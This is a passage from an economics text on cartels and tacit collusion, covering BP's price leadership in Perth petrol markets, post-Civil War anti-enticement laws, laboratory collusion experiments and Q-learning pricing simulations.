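Almost 80% of the 81 recent cartels ended when antitrust authorities intervened, so the sample consists mostly of cartels that got caught. It may miss cartels that failed within months, which would make the average duration look too long, and well-hidden cartels that are still running, which would make it look too short. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

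Confessions can distort the sample too, because a company in several cartels has reason to report the least profitable one first. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already under indictment for fixing vitamin prices, told the authorities about a second cartel, in the feed additive methionine, in return for lenient treatment. It didn't mention a third, in methylglucamine, which the authorities found later. A large producer had refused to join the methionine cartel, which no longer had much effect on prices, while the two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market.

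It can even be unclear when a cartel ended. Members of the organic peroxides cartel disagreed about whether their quarrels around 1992 had ended one cartel and started another, or had only interrupted their meetings.

Tacit collusion is even harder to study, because the firms hold no meetings that someone could later confess to. Levenstein and Suslow leave it out of their survey because researchers who study it spend most of their effort establishing that it happened. To observe it begin, a researcher needs daily prices from every seller in a market for years before and after. Such records exist for the gas stations in Perth, Western Australia.

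### How BP taught Perth to raise prices on Thursdays

Since January 2001, a state program called Fuelwatch has required Perth's gas stations to submit the next day's prices by 2 p.m. and keep them fixed for 24 hours from 6 a.m. The government publishes the prices online so that drivers can find cheap fuel, but rival stations can read them too. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, collected 1.6 million of these prices from 687 stations for 2001 to 2015.

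Gasoline prices in Perth had long moved in cycles. Most stations raised their prices by about 11 Australian cents a liter on one day and then cut them a little each day until the next jump. Before 2009, a jump could come on any day of the week, and the average cycle lasted from one to five weeks.

BP ran 22% of the stations, more than any other company. The oil price shock of 2008 and 2009 broke up the cycle, and BP restarted it in April 2009 by raising prices at all its stations every Wednesday. Its main rivals, the oil company Caltex and the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths, followed on Thursdays, so BP was more expensive for one day a week. In August Caltex moved its increase to Friday and the others did the same, which left BP's stations 10–15% more expensive than the rest for two days a week. BP kept to Wednesdays for four months, then switched to Fridays in December. With no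 company raising prices first, the cycle became unstable until February. BP and Caltex fought a price war in the middle of this period.

In March 2010 BP skipped its Wednesday increase for one week and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday. The following week Caltex, Coles and Woolworths all raised theirs on Thursday. BP went back to leading on Wednesdays, but with only some of its stations. That month it also resumed cutting prices by exactly two cents a day between jumps, which it had tried from April to June 2009. By April more than half of the stations at each of the four companies were doing the same. Prices now jumped every Thursday and then fell by two cents on each of the next six days.

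About ten weeks later, BP seems to have tested whether its rivals still needed a leader. It again skipped the Wednesday increase and raised prices at 40 stations on Thursday. Caltex raised prices at 33 that day, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday. BP went back to leading the next week and repeated the test five times from 2011 on. In the first two repeats, Coles and Woolworths raised prices on Thursday without waiting for a signal. BP gradually led with fewer stations and stopped leading in August 2012. From then on, all four companies raised prices on the same day, although each had to submit its prices before it could see the others'.

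The BP stations that led on Wednesdays also showed rivals what to charge on Thursdays. In at least 90% of weeks, each rival's median Thursday price exactly matched the price those stations had set the day before. BP slowly raised the margin at those stations from 14.2 to 17 cents a liter between March 2010 and July 2012, and the other companies' margins rose with it. After BP stopped leading, Thursday prices varied more, but stations that had gone a cent or two above the median usually corrected this with a larger cut on Friday, so a station could try a higher price at little risk. Prices above the median were about three times as common as prices below it, and the Thursday margin kept growing, from about 16 cents in August 2012 to 19 in January 2015.

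The average margin over the wholesale price, across all days of the week, rose from 4.85 cents a liter before March 2010 to 10.01 cents after it. Margins rose across Australia in those years, so some of the increase was not specific to Perth. Byrne and de Roos estimate that margins in Perth rose by 1 to 3.49 cents a liter, or 19% to 64%, more than in other Australian cities, depending on the period they use for comparison. By those estimates, a driver filling a 50-liter tank would have paid between $0.50 and $1.75 extra.

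Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out that the companies talked. But if the companies had agreed on the pattern by telephone, they would have had little reason to spend three years testing it in public. Firms also adopted it at different speeds, as one would expect if they were working it out from prices. The theory in the previous section did not explain how firms find one collusive price among many. In Perth, BP chose a simple rule and accepted losses while the others learned it. Its size probably helped, because it could signal with a few stations and keep prices competitive at the rest, although Ivaldi and colleagues treated differences in size as an obstacle to collusion.

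### Do price cycles count as collusion?

Regular price cycles occur in many cities and are not proof of collusion. Research on Australian fuel prices, such as *Gasoline price cycle drivers*, belongs to a literature on Edgeworth cycles. In the standard model, by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, two sellers take turns setting prices. Each undercuts the other slightly to win its customers, until the price is so close to cost that another cut isn't worth making. Each would then like the other to raise its price first. Eventually one does, the other goes just below it, and the cuts begin again. Each seller responds only to the other's current price, and neither punishes the other for anything it did earlier.

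Perth looked much like this before 2010, when stations cut their prices until they were close to cost and then raised them sharply. Afterward, stations raised prices every Thursday, no matter how far above cost they still were. Most stations also kept their cuts to two cents, even though a slightly larger cut would have been quite profitable in the short run. Byrne and de Roos cite an estimate from another study that a station sells about 20% more fuel when it lowers its price by 1%. Because Perth already had a price cycle before 2010, the case for collusion there rests on how the cycle changed.

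There is less evidence that firms punish rivals for breaking a pricing pattern. In Perth, BP and Caltex had their price war before the new pattern settled, and there is no clear case of rivals punishing a station for breaking it. The evidence is stronger in Melbourne, where gas stations shared price data through a private platform. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes a dominant retailer that let a smaller one raise its prices a little later than everyone else. When the delay grew too long, the dominant retailer let the whole cycle collapse, and once priced below wholesale cost for four weeks in a row. Byrne, who also worked on this study, interprets this as both a punishment and a refusal to let the smaller firm wait two more hours.

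*Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes gas retailers who bargained through their prices for three years, with several kinds of price war, before they reached a stable pattern. Firms can evidently settle how to divide profits without talking, but it may take them years, and drivers get cheaper fuel in the meantime.

### Employers who bid for workers

Employers compete as buyers of labor, so wages are lower when they hold back from competing. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that employers are "always and every where in a sort of tacit, but constant and uniform combination" not to raise wages. He said that people seldom heard of this combination because it was the usual state of affairs, and that neighbors and fellow employers would reproach anyone who broke it. He also thought employers could hold out much longer than workers in a dispute, because a landlord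 or manufacturer might live for a year or two on savings, while many workers could not last a week without a job.

But Smith thought employers would abandon this restraint and bid against one another when they needed more workers than they could find. The American South after the Civil War is a severe test of both claims. Nearly four million formerly enslaved people became free to change employers, and the planters who had owned them suddenly had to hire workers.

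Planters complained at once about having to compete. Letters and articles from the period accuse them of "enticing" one another's workers, and one Louisiana sugar planter warned the others that by outbidding each other they were putting themselves at the workers' mercy. Recruiters also came from farther away. Trudeau's *Licensing Emigrant Agents and African American Migration* lists cotton planters, sugar growers, western railroads and Appalachian coal mines among the employers that hired "emigrant agents" to find Black workers in the South. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Competition and Coercion* (1977) that planters tried to hold wages down together but failed because they were competing for workers. Any planter who was short of hands at harvest could gain by paying a little more than the agreed wage.

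Southern legislatures then helped planters stop each other from hiring away workers by passing anti-enticement laws, which made it a crime to hire someone under contract to another employer. States first passed these laws right after the Civil War, but Northern military occupation made them mostly ineffective. They returned in the 1870s, when federal troops withdrew and planters regained political power. The laws mattered most for sharecroppers, who worked for a share of the crop, usually on one-year contracts.

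The courts applied these laws strictly. In 1885 an Alabama planter named William Tarpley hired a farm worker who had left another employer before his contract was up. Tarpley said he had not known about the contract, but the state's supreme court ruled that this was no defense. In 1923 courts in Arkansas found a plantation company guilty even though it had paid a sharecropper's previous employers for the right to hire him. An employer did not always need to sue. When John Bridges, a Black worker in North Carolina, quit over his wages in 1911, his former employer followed him from job to job and threatened to sue each new employer.

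The fine made deviation less profitable. A planter who lost a sharecropper could leave the punishment to a court, whereas tacit colluders have to punish a rival themselves, which usually reduces their own profits.

### What the fines did

Naidu (2010), in *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*, estimated the effect of the fines from differences in their size across states and over time. The most direct evidence comes from a 1930s survey of 172 Black farmers in Jefferson County, Arkansas, who reported the years they had moved and the kind of work they had done, in some cases as far back as 1890. If the law worked, a higher fine should have kept sharecroppers in place but had less effect on day laborers, who rarely had long contracts, and Naidu found this pattern. Doubling the maximum fine from its average of $126 reduced a sharecropper's chance of moving in a given year from about 17%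 to 12%. Sharecroppers also became less likely to advance to renting or owning land.

Naidu compared farm wages in the eleven former Confederate states from the return of planter rule to 1930 and found that doubling the fine was associated with wages about 1% lower. The wage data mostly describe day laborers, whom the law affected only indirectly, so the effect on sharecroppers was probably larger. In the 1940 census, the earnings of Black men on Southern farms rose more slowly with age if the men had spent their working lives under higher fines, as one would expect if the fines kept workers from moving to better jobs.

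The evidence is limited because Arkansas changed its fine only twice in the years the survey covers, and legislatures may have raised fines for reasons that also affected wages. Naidu checks for several of these reasons, including cotton prices and the laws that took the vote from Black citizens, and the wage effect remains. The estimates also compare high fines with low ones, so they do not show what workers would have earned without any such law.

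Other scholars give competition a much smaller part in this history. W. E. B. Du Bois called the South "simply an armed camp for intimidating black folk." Debts that rolled over from year to year tied many sharecroppers to their landlords, and states prosecuted Black workers for vagrancy and leased convicts to employers. *Constructing Labor Markets*, a study of how the value placed on Black labor changed between the 1830s and emancipation, describes the new labor market as free only in name in some cases. But the economic historian Gavin Wright pointed out that farm laborers changed employers often. Wages in the Southern states were also closer to each other than to wages in the North, as would be expected if planters competed within the region.

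The two views can be reconciled. Legislatures had no reason to fine planters for poaching workers unless planters were doing it, so the laws are evidence that planters competed for labor. They are also evidence that planters could use the state to restrict that competition. Debt, violence or the threat of prosecution could each keep a sharecropper from accepting a rival planter's offer, and so from benefiting from the competition.

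Black citizens also lost most of their power to resist such laws. Politicians have a reason to serve people who can vote, just as firms have a reason to serve customers. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* compares neighboring counties across state borders and finds that poll taxes and literacy tests each lowered turnout by 8–22%. Disenfranchisement also reduced teachers per child in Black schools by 10–23%, while the ratio in white schools did not change significantly. Politicians evidently had less reason to pay for Black schools once they no longer needed Black votes.

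### Rivals who borrow an enforcer

Like the planters, other businesses turned to the state when they could not restrain each other. American railroads in the nineteenth century repeatedly tried and failed to fix their rates. Some historians think the government created the Interstate Commerce Commission to impose the rates that the railroads could not maintain by agreement. The Japanese export cartels, which lasted ten years on average, had their government's active support. Levenstein and Suslow also describe cartels that persuaded governments to keep out new competitors, through export tariffs on potash or antidumping duties on citric acid.

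Enforcers do not always succeed. Nineteenth-century American salt producers had help from some state regulators, but each of their cartels still collapsed within a year or two because it was too easy for others to start making salt. Perth's gas stations had no enforcer, and they took more than three years to coordinate their prices. They took that long even with a market leader that was able to wait and a government program that showed each station every rival's price, which removed Stigler's problem of secret discounts.

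Collusion can continue after its enforcer is gone, as it did in the American steel industry. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write "codes of fair competition" that exempted them from antitrust law, in exchange for higher wages and other rights for employees. The Supreme Court struck the act down in 1935, but the steel producers kept cooperating, apart from mild bouts of competition when demand fell unexpectedly. The economist Jonathan Baker studied their prices and concluded that they had learned how to collude during their two years under the code.

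## Laboratory experiments with human players

Byrne and de Roos had fifteen years of Perth's posted prices and still could not rule out that the companies had talked. Experimenters can rule this out by seating participants at separate computers with no way to contact each other. Each participant runs a firm and is paid cash in proportion to its profits.

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, set up a typical laboratory market at the University of Exeter. In each round, every seller chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100, and 300 simulated customers each bought one unit from whoever charged least. Production cost nothing, and sellers who tied for the lowest price shared the customers. The sellers then saw all the prices. After 20 rounds, the game had a five-in-six chance of continuing to each further round, and this probability serves as the discount factor δ.

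The competitive price in this market is 0 or 1, and the joint-monopoly price is 100. Fonseca and Normann controlled when the sellers could talk, so they could compare prices with and without communication. Cartel records do not allow this comparison, because they cover only industries where firms chose to form a cartel.

### How many sellers are too many

The best-known experiment on group size is Huck, Normann and Oechssler's *Two are Few and Four are Many* (2001). It used Cournot competition, in which sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Sellers in such a market collude by producing less than they would in the one-round Nash equilibrium. If demand is linear and costs are equal, a monopolist produces half of the output that would bring the price down to cost. In equilibrium, two competing sellers together produce two thirds of that output, and four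 produce four fifths.

Huck and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and then ran markets of two, three, four and five sellers under the same rules. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three produced about the equilibrium amount, while groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced the equilibrium amount or more.

Fonseca and Normann found an even sharper drop when sellers set prices. The table shows the average price customers paid and the δ that the basic formula requires for collusion.

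| Sellers | Price without talking | Price with talking | δ must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 0.88 |

With δ at 5/6, or about 0.83, four sellers could have kept the price at 100 without talking, but their prices fell close to the competitive level within five rounds. Some sellers in the larger groups kept posting high prices, apparently as a signal, which raised the average posted price with eight sellers to 29. Nobody followed them, and a seller who posts 100 in this market sells nothing. BP was able to lead price increases in Perth because it still sold fuel on days when its price was higher than its rivals'.

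*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several later experiments in which smaller groups colluded more. But Fonseca and Normann warn against treating any particular number of sellers as a general limit, since other features of the market also matter. Any such limit may also apply only to people. In markets of four language-model sellers, Lee found that two of the four models tested captured 72% and 79% of the available gain from collusion.

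### What talking adds

In the second half of most of the Exeter sessions, sellers could send each other typed messages for one minute before each round. Prices rose in all 24 markets. Prices were slightly higher in markets with eight sellers who could communicate than in markets with two who could not.

Talking raised the price by about 43 for pairs and about 75 for groups of four. Pairs gained less because they were already colluding without talking. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, argue that firms in markets where tacit collusion is easy may not bother to form a cartel. That would help explain why studies of real cartels find no simple relationship between the number of firms and collusion, even if small groups collude more easily.

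In six other markets, groups of four could talk at first but not later. Their average price was 89.0 while they could talk and 67.0 afterward, compared with 6.0 for groups of four that had not yet talked. Groups that did not talk in either half averaged 2.8 and then 5.7, so practice does not explain the high prices. Prices in the groups that had talked did drift down, and six markets is a small sample, but the result supports the earlier worry that past conversations can keep prices high.

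In theory, the messages should not have changed incentives, because they were not binding and a seller who undercut the others gained just as much as before. They could help sellers settle on one of the many possible prices, but eight sellers kept their price at 55 even though, according to the formula, they could not sustain collusion at all. Talking was less useful for repairing collusion once it had failed. When the price in a four-seller market was below 99, it returned to 100 in the next round only 9% of the time, and with eight sellers 1% of the time.

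### Patience, temptation and doubt

Most of the experimental evidence on patience comes from the prisoner's dilemma, the game in the earlier table of gas station profits. Cooperating in this game means choosing the high price. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, a participant played with one partner until the game ended at random, then started a new game with someone else.

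Participants responded more strongly to δ with practice. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a participant's first game, and from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. Participants had learned to cooperate more when the game would probably last and less when it would not. The first experiments of this kind, in the 1970s and 1980s, found only weak effects of δ, probably because participants played a single game under each set of conditions.

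The temptation to cheat, g, and the loss from cooperating with someone who cheats, ℓ, also matter. Dal Bó and Fréchette measure both relative to what the players gain by cooperating. In the gas station table, each station gains $40 when both charge the high price instead of the low one. A station that undercuts its neighbor gets another $20, so g is 0.5. One that charges the high price alone earns nothing instead of $60, so ℓ is 1.5.

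In this notation, the earlier threshold for cooperation to be possible in equilibrium is g/(1 + g), or one third for the stations. In the seventh game, 14% of participants cooperated in the first round when δ was below this threshold and 49% when it was above. Cooperation was more common above the threshold, as the theory predicts, but about half the players there still defected even though they could have sustained cooperation.

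The formula leaves out ℓ, which affects what people do. Suppose a station owner thinks the neighbor is equally likely to follow Friedman's grim trigger or to charge the low price every day. Starting with the high price is then worthwhile only if

δ ≥ (g + ℓ) / (1 + g + ℓ),

which is two thirds for the stations, twice the original threshold. Game theorists say that cooperation is risk dominant when δ meets this condition. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where cooperation was possible in equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in a game with a single round. Where it was risk dominant, 56% cooperated in the seventh game and 63% in the fifteenth.

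Even this stricter test leaves much of the variation in cooperation unexplained. Cooperation was risk dominant in two experiments with δ at 0.875. In one, g and ℓ were both 1/3, and 86% of participants cooperated. In the other, g was 0.5 and ℓ was 3.5, and only about a third of participants cooperated.

Doubt about the other players may also explain why group size matters more than the basic formula implies. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of keeping its price high, the chance that all of them do so falls to 51% with three rivals and 21% with seven. Messages between players can reduce this doubt without changing the incentives.

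### People and algorithms in the same market

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) compared people with pricing algorithms in the same simple market and also had people compete against the algorithms. The simulated customers would pay up to 4, the competitive benchmark price was 1, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after each round. The algorithms used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. They trained against each other beforehand and stopped learning before they faced people.

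| Market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

Pairs of algorithms colluded almost perfectly. Each person played three games, and pairs of people still colluded less than pairs of algorithms in the third, when they averaged 2.84. The average for groups of three people rose from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, when it no longer differed from the average for groups of three algorithms.

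One algorithm paired with one person did not lead that person to charge higher prices, since the difference between 2.61 and 2.48 is well within chance. The algorithm Werner used charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise charged 1. This rule punishes a price cut for one round and then lets prices recover, so a person can exploit it by charging 3 whenever the algorithm returns to 4.

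Against one algorithm, this trick earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, while cooperating earns 120 per round. Against two algorithms, the trick earns an average of 100 and cooperating earns 80. Yet Werner estimates that the same share of people, 29%, used the trick in each kind of market. Against one algorithm, 61% cooperated and 10% always charged the competitive price. Against two, 48% cooperated and 22% always charged the competitive price, although that 22% would have earned more by cooperating or using the trick.

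Prices were lowest when two people faced one algorithm. The algorithm returned to a price of 4 only after everyone had charged the same price, so the two people had to coordinate to benefit from it, and most failed. A different algorithm might have led to higher prices. Werner cites an earlier experiment in which a program that copied its rivals raised prices in a market with two people. In that experiment, it made no difference whether people knew they were playing against a program.

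Firms choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* reports an experiment in which some participants could hand their pricing to a collusive algorithm at the start of each game, while others received its recommendations and could override them. Prices were lower in both groups than among people who set prices unaided. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play the prisoner's dilemma against algorithms that either imitated humans or maximized profit. People cooperated to different degrees with the two kinds, and the theoretical threshold predicted their choices better against the profit-maximizing kind.

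In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of Q-learning algorithms in 12 versions of the prisoner's dilemma. They ran four of the versions with 240 new participants and took the human results for the rest from earlier experiments. People cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In one version with a discount factor (δ) of 0.75, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the algorithms less than 1%. The gap remained when the algorithms kept changing partners, as people do in the laboratory.

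This result differs from Werner's for pairs, but the two studies used different settings for their algorithms. Kasberger and colleagues used standard settings, while Werner chose the best-performing ones from a large range. When Kasberger and colleagues made their algorithms experiment much more during training, the algorithms colluded more than people by two to four percentage points in two of the versions with δ at 0.95. Werner's two-seller market had the same δ, and its algorithms had also experimented heavily. Well-tuned algorithms can therefore collude more than people when there are two sellers and the future matters a lot, but Q-learning algorithms do not collude more than people in general.

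People also punish differently from algorithms. In the most cooperative versions, people mostly used grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Grim trigger is Friedman's threat to stop cooperating for good, which the sugar refiners never carried out. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. The algorithms that kept the same partner mostly used more forgiving rules, and some alternated with their partner between both cooperating and both defecting.

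### Students, small sums and simulated customers

Most participants in these experiments are students playing for small sums. They earned an average of £13.71 in Exeter and €11.30 in Werner's experiment. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* mentions one study that also recruited managers. In that study, when participants could not talk, pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant among the managers. It is therefore unclear how executives would behave with their company's profits at stake.

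Longer games change some of the results. An earlier study found that competitive markets slowly became collusive over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment and found the same for pairs, but none of their groups of four became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the competitive benchmark. Slow learning therefore does not seem to explain why four sellers fail to collude. However, firms can spend years testing signals, as BP did, and have far more at stake.

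In other ways, the laboratory makes collusion easier than it is in many real markets. Sellers usually see every price after every round, so nobody can offer the secret discounts that Stigler worried about. No newcomer can enter and undercut them. The customers in Exeter and in Werner's experiment were computer programs that bought at any price up to a fixed limit. They could not wait for a better offer or place one large order to tempt a seller into cheating. Higher prices also cost no real person money, so these experiments did not test whether concern for customers would keep sellers from raising prices.

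## Simulations with learning algorithms

Werner's algorithms had finished learning before they interacted with people. Other economists have studied the learning process by having programs that cannot communicate set prices against each other in simulated markets, sometimes for millions of rounds. The experimenter can inspect each program's full strategy and see how it would respond to a price cut that never occurred.

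### How Q-learning works

Most of these studies use Q-learning. The program keeps a table with one row for each situation it can face and one column for each price it can charge. In the simplest version, the situation is just the prices that all sellers charged in the last round. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total discounted profit from charging that price now and the best available prices afterward. After every round, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

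new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the new situation).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest round counts against everything before it.

In the earlier logit market with two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.93. Suppose δ is 0.95, α is 0.15, and both sellers have just charged 1.93. In the program's table, cutting to 1.47 is worth 6.00 and staying at 1.93 is worth 5.90, so it cuts and earns 0.37 that round. The best entry in its table for the new pair of prices is only 5.00, because its rival has usually answered cuts with cuts. The value of cutting based on this round is therefore 0.37 + 0.95 × 5.00 = 5.12, and the estimate in the table falls to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 5.12 = 5.87. This is below 5.90, so the next time both prices are 1.93, the program will keep its price there.

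The program also charges random prices, often at first and less often later, because it would learn nothing about other prices if it always chose the one that looked best. A single Q-learning program has been proven to find the best strategy in a stable environment if it experiments enough. Nobody has a comparable proof for two programs that learn at the same time, because each one's best strategy changes as the other learns, so researchers have to simulate the market to see what happens.

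### Two programs in one market

Calvano and colleagues did this in the study that started most of the later work. Each program could charge 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level, so its table had 3,375 cells. In the main experiment, each program still picked about two thirds of its prices at random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2% after a million. Each simulated market ran until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. This usually took between 400,000 and several million rounds, or a few seconds of computer time.

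The simulations covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, with 1,000 markets for each. The average collusion index, Δ, was between 70% and 90% for these combinations and 85% in the main experiment. Prices were usually somewhat below the monopoly level. Both programs settled on the same constant price in only about a quarter of the markets. In the rest, they charged different prices, cycled through prices, or did both.

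The computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had earlier found that Q-learning programs kept prices high by restricting output even when they had no memory and so could not punish rivals. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested their own programs in markets where collusion should be impossible. When they lowered δ to 0.35, slightly below the threshold for sustaining the monopoly price, Δ fell to 16%, of which rounding to the nearest available price could account for 12 points. Programs without memory also priced close to the competitive level.

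They then forced one program to cut its price for a single round after both strategies had settled. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically responded by cutting to about 1.54, and prices climbed back within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs charged even less in the next round, which suggests that prices weren't just drifting back to a resting point. No program learned Friedman's grim trigger. With so much random experimentation, that strategy would have trapped both sellers in a price war after one accidental cut.

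Δ fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Some of this decline comes from slower learning, since each program's table grows to more than 750,000 cells with four sellers. With three sellers, more experimentation raised Δ to about 75%. In Exeter, groups of four people who could not talk ended up close to the competitive price, although that market was different.

Other conditions that hinder collusion in theory also reduced it in the simulations. When one seller's cost was half the other's, Δ fell to 76%, and the less efficient seller got a disproportionate share of the gain. Entry reduced collusion most. When another seller entered and left at random, Δ dropped below 60%, and punishments became so mild that undercutting was often profitable.

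### Sellers who take turns

Competing programs rarely change their prices at the same moment. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices, as in the Maskin and Tirole model behind Edgeworth cycles. They sold an identical product at one of seven prices, and each could see only its rival's current price. Of 1,000 markets, 667 ended in an equilibrium with a constant price above the competitive benchmark, 241 of them at the joint-monopoly price. When Klein forced a price cut in those 241 markets, prices spiraled down for a few rounds and then jumped back.

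With 25 possible prices, the programs almost never reached an equilibrium and instead produced price cycles much like those in Perth before 2010. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but one program always bore the cost of raising its price first, while the other benefited. Buyers paid high prices partly because the first program failed to learn a strategy that would have earned it more.

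### Collusion or a failure to learn?

In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue that failed learning also explains much of the earlier result. They reduced the logit market to two prices, 1.47 and 1.93, so they could list every pair of strategies. Only three pairs are equilibria when the sellers are patient and have stopped experimenting. In the first, both sellers always charge the low price. In the second, both use grim trigger. In the third, both use "win-stay, lose-shift," the rule Werner's algorithm used, and charge the high price only after a round in which their prices matched.

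In 1,000 simulated markets, 41% ended with both programs using win-stay, lose-shift, 2% with both using grim trigger, and 4% with both charging constant low prices. The other 53% ended in strategies that were not an equilibrium, so at least one program could have earned more by changing its strategy. By the end, though, both programs charged the high price about 75% of the time. Many of the high prices therefore did not depend on a punishment that made undercutting unprofitable.

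Den Boer and colleagues also show that forcing a price cut can wrongly suggest collusion. In their example, a forced cut by the first seller leads to one round of low prices and then a return to high ones, as it would under collusion. But if the second seller undercuts the first, the first keeps charging the high price instead of punishing it, so the second could earn 0.37 in every round instead of 0.34. An experimenter who forces only the first seller to cut its price would miss this.

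But Calvano and colleagues also calculated each program's best possible reply to the other's final strategy. In half of the main experiment's markets, both programs were using that reply, and Δ averaged 85%. A price well above the competitive level can survive in equilibrium only if undercutting does not pay, so bad learning cannot explain the high prices in those markets. Across all the markets, programs fell short of the best reply by only 0.2% on average. The two-price result may not carry over to a market with 15 prices.

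Some critics blame particular features of the learning rule. Den Boer and colleagues report that Abada and Lambin suspected too little experimentation. This does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Δ tended to be highest in Calvano and colleagues' simulations when the programs experimented a lot, and extra experimentation also increased collusion in some of Kasberger and colleagues' games.

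Asker, Fershtman and Pakes instead changed how the program updates. Their faster program also works out what every other price would have earned in the last round, and prices became competitive. They had also studied programs that update only their estimate for the price they charged. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that those programs explored mechanically, whereas programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. If both findings hold, the prices customers pay can depend on a detail of how the software learns, which customers cannot see.

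Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated trading algorithms in a financial market and found supracompetitive profits under a wide range of conditions, with two different causes within the same model. When random trading added little noise and many investors ignored information, the algorithms sustained these profits by learning to punish deviations. Under other conditions, the profits came from a learning bias that made the algorithms discard some strategies too readily.

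### Too slow to matter?

A firm may not be willing to wait for a Q-learning program to collude. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, at a δ of 0.95, profits after the first 165 rounds add less than 0.1% to a firm's total discounted profit. During those first 165 rounds, the programs in the original study price almost entirely at random. They earn 0.28 per round, more than the competitive profit of 0.22, but only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price. When the available prices are spread evenly around the competitive price, random pricing earns 0.17.

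A δ of 0.95 is very low if a round lasts a few minutes, so a real firm would care about many more than 165 rounds. But in the two-price market, the equilibria with punishment disappeared as δ approached 1, perhaps because the programs stopped experimenting before their estimates had grown to the right size.

Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is a problem but note that profits start to rise long before strategies settle. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation first. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old rival. Δ then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studies pricing programs that adapt after deployment. *The Computable but Not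 Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that programs that began with pre-trained strategies reached high prices much faster than in earlier experiments.

The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in June 2026 adds that Q-learning earns less than the first alternative pricing rule its authors tried. Both firms would also have to start the same program at the same moment, with the same settings and list of prices. That much coordination suggests an explicit cartel. These are good reasons to doubt that firms will collude by accident because each installs Q-learning. They apply less to other software, and den Boer and colleagues themselves think someone could build a program that colludes well. Many firms use much simpler methods than Q-learning, and simple methods can raise prices without any punishment.

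### What no-regret learning guarantees

Computer scientists often judge a learning program by its regret. In Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, the regret after n rounds is

(total profit of the best single price in hindsight − actual total profit) / n.

If a gas station earned $1,500 over ten days, and the best fixed price would have earned $1,960 against the same rival prices, its regret is $46 a day. A no-regret algorithm makes this figure shrink toward zero over time, whatever the rivals do.

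One such algorithm, exponential weights, chooses prices at random but favors those that would have earned the most so far. It requires knowing the profit each price would have earned, which a station can work out from its neighbor's sign. Hartline's bound on its regret is 2h√(ln k / n), where h is the largest possible profit in a round, k is the number of prices, and n is the number of rounds. For a station with 50 possible prices and a maximum profit of $500 a day, the bound is about $20 a day after 10,000 days.

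A stricter standard, swap regret, also considers each price separately. A station has swap regret if it would have earned more by charging, say, $1.75 every time it charged $1.90. If no seller has swap regret in the long run, their behavior together approaches a correlated equilibrium of a single round, in which no seller can gain by replacing one of its prices with another, given what its rivals charge on the days it uses that price. In the gas station market, only prices within a few cents of cost can satisfy this condition, because the station with the highest price could always earn more by lowering it.

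The ordinary standard gives a weaker guarantee, but some algorithms that meet it do better in practice. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) cites a proof by Bichler and colleagues that prices in repeated competition converge to the Nash equilibrium when all sellers use algorithms from a class that includes exponential weights. Both guarantees require every seller to learn in this way.

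### High prices without threats

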